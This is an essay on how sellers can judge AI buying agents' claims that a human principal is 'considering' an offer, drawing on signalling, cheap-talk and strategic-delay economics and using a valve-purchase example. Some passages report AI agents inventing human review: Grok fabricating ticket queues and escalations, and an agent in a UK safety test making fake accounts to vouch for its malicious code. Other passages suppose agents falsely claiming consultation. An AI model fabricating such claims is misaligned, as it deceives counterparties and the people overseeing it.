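If confirmation is voluntary, a buyer can refuse to confirm anything, but refusing may look suspicious. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how voluntary disclosure can become nearly compulsory. Their argument, known as unravelling, concerns sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Sellers with the best goods do so first. Customers then think less of any goods whose quality is unproven, so sellers with the next-best goods prove theirs too, and so on until only those with the worst goods stay silent.

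When a buyer's principal has seen the offer, the buyer can easily use a confirmation to prove that someone signed for it. Once most such buyers do, sellers assume that an agent that sends no confirmation hasn't consulted its principal. A seller might then reserve stock only for buyers who confirm, so a buyer who values privacy would have to choose between signing and losing the valves.

Limits could unravel as well. Suppose five buyers have limits of $40, $41, $42, $43 and $44, and the seller charges each buyer what it believes their limit is. It charges silent buyers the average, $42. The buyers with limits of $40 and $41 can't pay that, so they prove their limits. The average of the rest is now $43, so the $42 buyer does the same. The average then rises to $43.50, so the $43 buyer proves their limit too. Only the $44 buyer is still silent, and the seller can work out that limit as well.

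This depends on buyers being able to prove that they can't pay more. An ordinary mandate doesn't prove that, because there may be a second mandate with a higher limit. Here that flaw protects the buyer's privacy, but a complete register of mandates that sellers could search would remove the protection.

Unravelling can also stop for more ordinary reasons. If a careful answer takes the head of purchasing three minutes and the order is worth $2,000, silence probably means only that confirming wasn't worth the time. If many small firms have no system for signing, the seller can't tell a firm that is unable to confirm from one that is unwilling.

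Sellers may also fail to draw the conclusion. In laboratory games, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players weren't suspicious enough of others who withheld information. The sellers in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiment who at first ignored the buyers' timing made a similar mistake. A seller's AI agent could record every response time and missing confirmation, so buyers may not be able to rely on such mistakes for long.

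A trading platform could prevent much of the pressure on buyers to disclose more by fixing what a confirmation contains. Every buyer's confirmation could show only the company's name, the offer's hash and one of the four responses, and be released on the hour. Buyers then couldn't use the platform to prove more, so sellers would have no reason to suspect those who didn't. Buyers could still show a seller their limits or reading times privately, and if enough of them did, the pressure would return.

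## Does a valid confirmation distinguish consultation from stalling?

Suppose the buyer's firm keeps its limit and reading times to itself but sends the valve seller a signed "seen but undecided" at 10:07. The signature is valid, and the seller has to decide whether to keep 10,000 valves off the market until 17:00. That depends on why the buyer hasn't said yes or no. When an agent says that its principal is considering an offer, there are three main possibilities:

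- The head of purchasing is trying to decide, perhaps with an engineer's help.
- The agent invented the claim, and nobody at the firm has seen the offer.
- The head of purchasing has seen the offer and wants delay.

A principal can have good reasons to stall. If an offer stays open until 17:00, the buyer can wait at no cost to see how the price of brass moves. If the price rises during the day, the buyer accepts $41.50, and if it falls, the buyer asks for a new price. The buyer can also use the time to ask two other suppliers to beat the offer.

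A key that the agent can't reach works well against invented claims of human review. To get a signature, the agent has to show the offer to the head of purchasing, which makes the claim true, though later than the agent said. Asking for confirmations may therefore do more good by making agents consult than by catching those that don't. But a head of purchasing who wants to stall can also look at the offer and sign at once, and no device can detect whether they are still undecided.

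### What the seller learns from a confirmation

The first two columns of figures in this table are invented. The last two follow from Bayes' rule:

| Explanation | Probability at first | Chance of a confirmation within a day | Probability after a confirmation | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real consultation | 50% | 90% | 65% | 16% |
| Invented claim | 20% | 2% | 1% | 64% |
| Stalling principal | 30% | 80% | 35% | 20% |

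(The third column adds up to 101% because of rounding, as does nothing else here.)

For real consultation, the calculation after a confirmation is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.694 ≈ 65%

The 2% allows for an agent that has obtained the key or registered one of its own. The 90% is not 100% because some honest principals are on a plane or forget to sign.

A valid confirmation almost eliminates the possibility that the claim of consultation was invented. But a sincere principal is only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely to produce one as a stalling principal, so the odds of sincere consultation to stalling rise only from 1.67 to 1.88. The probability of stalling also rises, from 30% to 35%, because an invented claim is now so unlikely.

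The seller would learn more from a missing confirmation than from a valid one. Suppose the chance of a sale is 50% after a real consultation, 20% after a stall and 10% after an invented claim. The seller's overall chance of a sale is 33% at first. It rises to 39% after a confirmation and falls to about 19% without one. A seller with another customer waiting might reasonably hold the valves at 33% or 39% and release them at 19%.

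This works only if most buyers can send confirmations. If one buyer in ten has the software, and the figures above apply only to those buyers, the absence of a confirmation barely changes the probabilities, which become 49%, 21% and 30%.

### How often do agents invent a consultation?

Nobody seems to have measured this, so the 20% is a guess. The closest documented case is in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which describes how xAI's chatbot Grok invented review queues, ticket numbers, waits of 48 to 72 hours and escalation to human teams. This was one of 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that the paper identified in more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations posted on X. In each incident, a system seemed to pursue unwanted goals covertly or did something related.

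An invented queue is quite similar to the valve agent's claim, since both can be used to explain a silence and ask the other person to be patient. But people chose which incidents to post, so the incidents don't show how often this happens.

In a British government security test in July 2026, an agent also invented a reviewer for its malicious code. It created several fake accounts, and one of them claimed to have checked the code and found it clean, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). The developers had removed the model's usual safeguards for the test, and a human maintainer rejected the code.

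Neither case was a negotiation. No published case appears to involve an agent falsely telling a counterparty that its principal was considering an offer. Such a case would be hard to discover, because the counterparty seldom learns what happened on the other side.

### Why a touch doesn't separate the two kinds of principal

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, considers a house seller who wants the buyer to believe that she values the house highly. She can't just say so, because a seller who values it less would say the same. "Words must be backed up by actions", and the action has to be one that a seller who values the house less would find unattractive.

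For confirmations, this gives two conditions:

- cost of confirming to a sincere principal < what being believed is worth to them
- cost of confirming to a stalling principal > what the delay is worth to them

Suppose the delay is worth $600 to a stalling head of purchasing whose time costs $90 an hour. Ten seconds with the phone costs 25 cents, which easily meets the first condition but falls short of the second by a factor of 2,400. Better cryptography doesn't help, because it makes signing harder for the agent but not for the person with the key. A principal who signs without reading spends even less time.

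Economists call free, non-binding and unverifiable statements cheap talk. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) gives an example of how cheap talk fails even when both sides would gain from honesty. A buyer values an item at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%. The item costs the seller $40 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise nothing. Without talk, the seller always charges $50 and earns $11.90 on average, while the buyer gains $2.50.

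The buyer then proposes a code. "A" means the item is worth $100 or $10 to them, and "B" means $50. After hearing "A", the seller should charge $100 if the item cost $40 and $10 if it cost nothing. After "B", the seller should charge $50. If the buyer stuck to the code, the seller would earn $15.60 and the buyer would gain $2.70, so both would be better off.

But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B", and would gain $24 on average by saying "A". The seller can work this out, and so ignores the message and charges $50 as before. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove more generally that with one item, one sale and a price that the seller posts at the end, no amount of free talk improves the expected result for either side.

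Their model has no delay, so it applies only loosely to the valves. It also doesn't imply that all talk is useless. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) titled an earlier paper *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, and Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that talk can help when there are several goods or when the same parties trade repeatedly.

In one example, a car dealer has a single car, whose colour the buyer doesn't yet know. If the buyer first says which colour they prefer, the dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's gain from $0.50 to $2. The buyer has a reason to be honest, because an enthusiast who prefers red but says "blue" would pay $46 for a red car instead of $40.

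This suggests that the valve buyer should say something more specific than "undecided". "We're choosing between brass and steel" helps a seller who stocks both, and a buyer who invents that choice may get an offer for the wrong valves. "Our engineer needs the pressure certificate" lets the seller remove the reason for waiting by sending it. A stalling buyer could still invent another question, but the third or fourth would look suspicious.

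A message that anyone can send easily can also distinguish senders if only one kind wants the response it brings. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2019), Backus, Blake and Tadelis found that online sellers who listed items at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will take less for a quick sale. A patient seller can type a round number just as easily, but doesn't want the lower offers. Sincere and stalling buyers both benefit from the extra time that "seen but undecided" brings, so that message doesn't distinguish them.

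### When the agent's hands are tied

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains why a buyer may want an agent with too little authority. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer whose board of directors has told its agent to pay at most $16,000. The board can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent gets a better price than the directors could have got in person, because they would have been free to give in.

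The seller must be able to see that the limit is real and that nobody can change it in time. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so the buyer does best to make the limit real and then show the evidence. In the valve purchase, a signed $40 mandate could be part of that evidence, although a second mandate with a higher limit may exist.

A confirmation at 10:07 would ruin this tactic because it proves that someone with the authority to pay more is available and has the offer. The agent's claim at 10:05 that its principal is considering the offer would ruin it too. A buyer who wants to use Schelling's tactic should therefore have the agent say that $40 is final and that nobody can approve more before 17:00. If the agent says that it is asking its principal, it gains time but loses the advantage of being unable to offer more.

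Committing to a limit is also risky. If the buyer has committed to pay less than $41.50 and the seller has committed to accept no less than that, there is no sale, even though the buyer would have paid $43. And a limit that a third party can lift isn't really fixed, because, as Schelling points out, the other side can ask the third party to lift it. Here, the third party is the head of purchasing, whom the seller may be able to contact directly.

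### When delay is the message

Economic theory also suggests that a stalling principal might be eager to confirm. In Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), the parties choose how long to wait between offers and use delay to signal the strength of their position. The delay doesn't disappear as the shortest possible time between offers approaches zero, so faster negotiating software wouldn't necessarily end it.

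The reason is that waiting costs most to the people who gain most from the deal. Cramton writes the buyer's gain as:

gain = e^(−*rt*) × (value − price)

Here *t* is the delay and *r* measures impatience. Suppose that the seller doesn't know whether the valves are worth $50 or $43 each to the buyer, and that a long enough wait would persuade it to lower its price from $41.50 to $40.

| Value to the buyer | Gain from accepting now | Gain at $40, before the cost of waiting | Waits if waiting costs less than |
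|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $8.50 | $10.00 | 15% of the gain |
| $43 | $1.50 | $3.00 | 50% of the gain |

If waiting costs between 15% and 50% of the gain, only the buyer with the $43 value waits, and the seller can believe the signal. If it costs less than 15%, both buyers wait and the seller learns nothing from the wait. Seven hours will rarely cost a firm 15% of its gain, unless a production line has stopped for lack of valves. So a wait until 17:00 is a poor signal in most purchases, though a wait of several weeks might be a good one.

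Delay works as a signal only if the seller thinks the buyer chose it. A signed "seen but undecided" suggests that the buyer did, so a confirmation meant to expose stalling could make stalling more persuasive.

Some evidence comes from real sales. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, studied millions of eBay negotiations, in which buyers took an average of 6.1 hours to make a counteroffer. Slow responders may differ from others in many ways, so Fong and Waisman estimated the effect of delay from each person's behaviour in an earlier negotiation with someone else over a different item.

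When a buyer's delay doubled, the seller became:

- 1.3 percentage points more likely to accept;
- 2.1 points less likely to make another counteroffer;
- 0.9 points more likely to refuse.

Buyers' delays had no detectable effect on the final price or on whether the item sold, so these buyers seem to have gained very little by stalling. When sellers doubled their delay, the chance of a sale fell by 1.3 percentage points. Fong and Waisman say the pattern fits Cramton's theory, but they can't tell whether anyone delayed on purpose. Delay may also work differently in purchases of $415,000.

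The eBay results make a buyer's delay harder to interpret. Buyers who took longer to counter also tended to offer less relative to the price of similar goods, which suggests that they valued the item less. But in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, buyers who took longer to refuse a price were the ones who had most to gain from accepting it. A slow answer can therefore mean that the buyer finds the price tempting or that they don't much need the goods. The valve seller should hold firm or offer a tiny cut in the first case, but may need to offer a large one in the second. The seller would need to know whether the buyer spent the time thinking or waiting, which the confirmation doesn't show.

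### What estate agents confirm to each other

American estate agents have a rule for a similar problem. A buyer's broker sends an offer to the broker who represents the seller of a house, and can't see whether that broker passes it on. Under Standard of Practice 1-7 of the National Association of Realtors, the buyer's broker may ask in writing for an answer. According to GAAR's *What's New in NAR's 2026 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*, the seller's broker must then provide, as soon as practical, one of two documents:

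- a written affirmation that they have submitted the offer to the seller;
- a written notice that the seller has waived the obligation to present it.

The rule isn't new. The National Association of Realtors' *2018 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice* already required the affirmation.

The affirmation covers only delivery. The seller may have left the offer unopened, privately rejected it within seconds, or decided to keep the buyer waiting for a week. The broker doesn't have to say which, and often wouldn't know. The broker also signs the affirmation, so the buyer's side relies on the word of the person it was worried about. Unlike a human broker, an AI agent has no reputation or membership to lose, which is a reason to want the principal's own signature in the valve deal.

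The notice of waiver is worth copying because it gives a broker an honest way to say that the seller won't look at offers. The valve buyer's agent could send smaller sellers a signed notice that it decides on their orders without consulting a human. It would then have less reason to pretend that it had consulted one.

Some listing services go further. One service's *Selling Procedures* give the buyer's broker the right to take part when the seller's broker presents the offer, but not to be present while the seller and the seller's broker discuss or evaluate it. The buyer's side can see that the offer arrived, and the seller can still consider it in private. The valve seller could get something similar by sending its offer directly to the buyer's approval page, with a copy to the agent.

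### Direct contact

The valve seller can also phone the head of purchasing and ask whether they have the offer. If they have never heard of it, the seller knows the agent's claim is false without needing any special software. But a call isn't much better than a signature at exposing a stall, because a head of purchasing who is stalling can say "we're still looking at it" as easily as they can sign a statement saying so.

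The buyer probably won't want forty such calls a day, and each one gives a seller the chance to push the person with the most authority into a concession. The two firms should probably agree in advance that either side may call about offers above some amount, and keep smaller deals between the agents.

### Offers that expire sooner

A seller who can't tell why it is waiting can still limit how long it waits. If the $41.50 offer closes at 11:00 instead of 17:00, a stall delays the seller by one hour instead of seven. On eBay, the other party has 48 hours to respond to an offer, and each side can make up to three offers, according to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*. Six offers of 48 hours each limit a negotiation to twelve days. A deadline for each offer wouldn't be enough by itself, because a stalling buyer could keep making trivial counteroffers.

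A short deadline applies to every buyer, so the seller also loses honest buyers whose engineer is out until the afternoon. The deadline also has to be believable. If the seller has no other customer, the buyer can let an 11:00 deadline pass and expect the same offer at 11:05.

Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* contains a subtler objection. In its model, a seller who can break off and sell elsewhere may end up worse off. The threat makes it harder for a buyer who values the goods less to show this by waiting, so buyers who value the goods highly no longer always accept at once. This matters only where delay was a useful signal, and a few hours' delay over valves probably isn't.

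### A fee for waiting

A fee can meet the signalling condition that a touch fails. Suppose the delay is worth $600 to a sincere buyer and also to a stalling one. With a flat fee of $500, both pay, and with $700, neither does. A refund changes this. The seller could charge $1,000 to hold the valves until 17:00 and return it if the buyer places the order. Using the earlier chances of a sale:

- a sincere buyer loses the fee half the time, so expects to pay $500 and takes the deal;
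- a stalling buyer loses it four times in five, so expects to pay $800 and declines.

Any refundable fee between $750 and $1,200 would separate the sincere buyer from the stalling one. But if the delay is worth $2,000 to the stalling buyer, perhaps because brass prices are volatile, the fee would have to exceed $2,500 to deter them, and the sincere buyer wouldn't pay that. A refundable fee also does little to deter a buyer who plans to accept at 16:59 unless something better turns up, since that buyer will usually get the money back.

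Many sellers may do better to keep the fee and stop worrying about motives. If holding the valves for a day costs the seller $400, a $500 fee covers it whether the buyer is thinking or stalling. But the fee doesn't prove that anyone consulted the principal, because an agent with permission to spend could pay it by itself.

### A promise to answer by a certain time

The buyer's confirmation could also contain a deadline, such as "seen but undecided; will answer by 14:00, and silence means no". The approval page would add the time to the message that the head of purchasing signs. The seller would get the valves back by 14:00. Unlike an early expiry set by the seller, this lets the buyer choose a time that fits the engineer's return.

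A stalling buyer can promise 14:00 too, wait until then and refuse. In a single deal, the promise therefore limits the stall without exposing it. Between firms that trade regularly, the seller can keep score. Suppose that each buyer is consistently sincere or consistently stalling, and that delays end in an order 50% and 20% of the time respectively. If we leave out invented claims, the seller starts with a 63% chance that the buyer is sincere. After five delays without an order, this falls to 14%:

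(5 / 3) × (0.5 / 0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.16, or odds of about 1 to 6

If three of the five delays had ended in an order, it would have risen to 91%. Real buyers are less consistent, and a sincere one may refuse five times because the seller is too expensive. But sellers will eventually stop giving time to a buyer who keeps asking for it and never buys, so a firm that wants future offers has some reason not to stall.

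The firms could combine the deadline with a fee by letting the buyer choose how long to wait at $100 an hour. A head of purchasing who needs twenty minutes with an engineer would ask for an hour, while one who wants to watch the brass market until 17:00 would have to pay for the day. The signature helps by showing that the principal's key, and not just the agent's, was used to approve the deadline and the charge. If 14:00 passes without an answer, the seller can sell the valves and send the bill without having to prove the buyer's motive.
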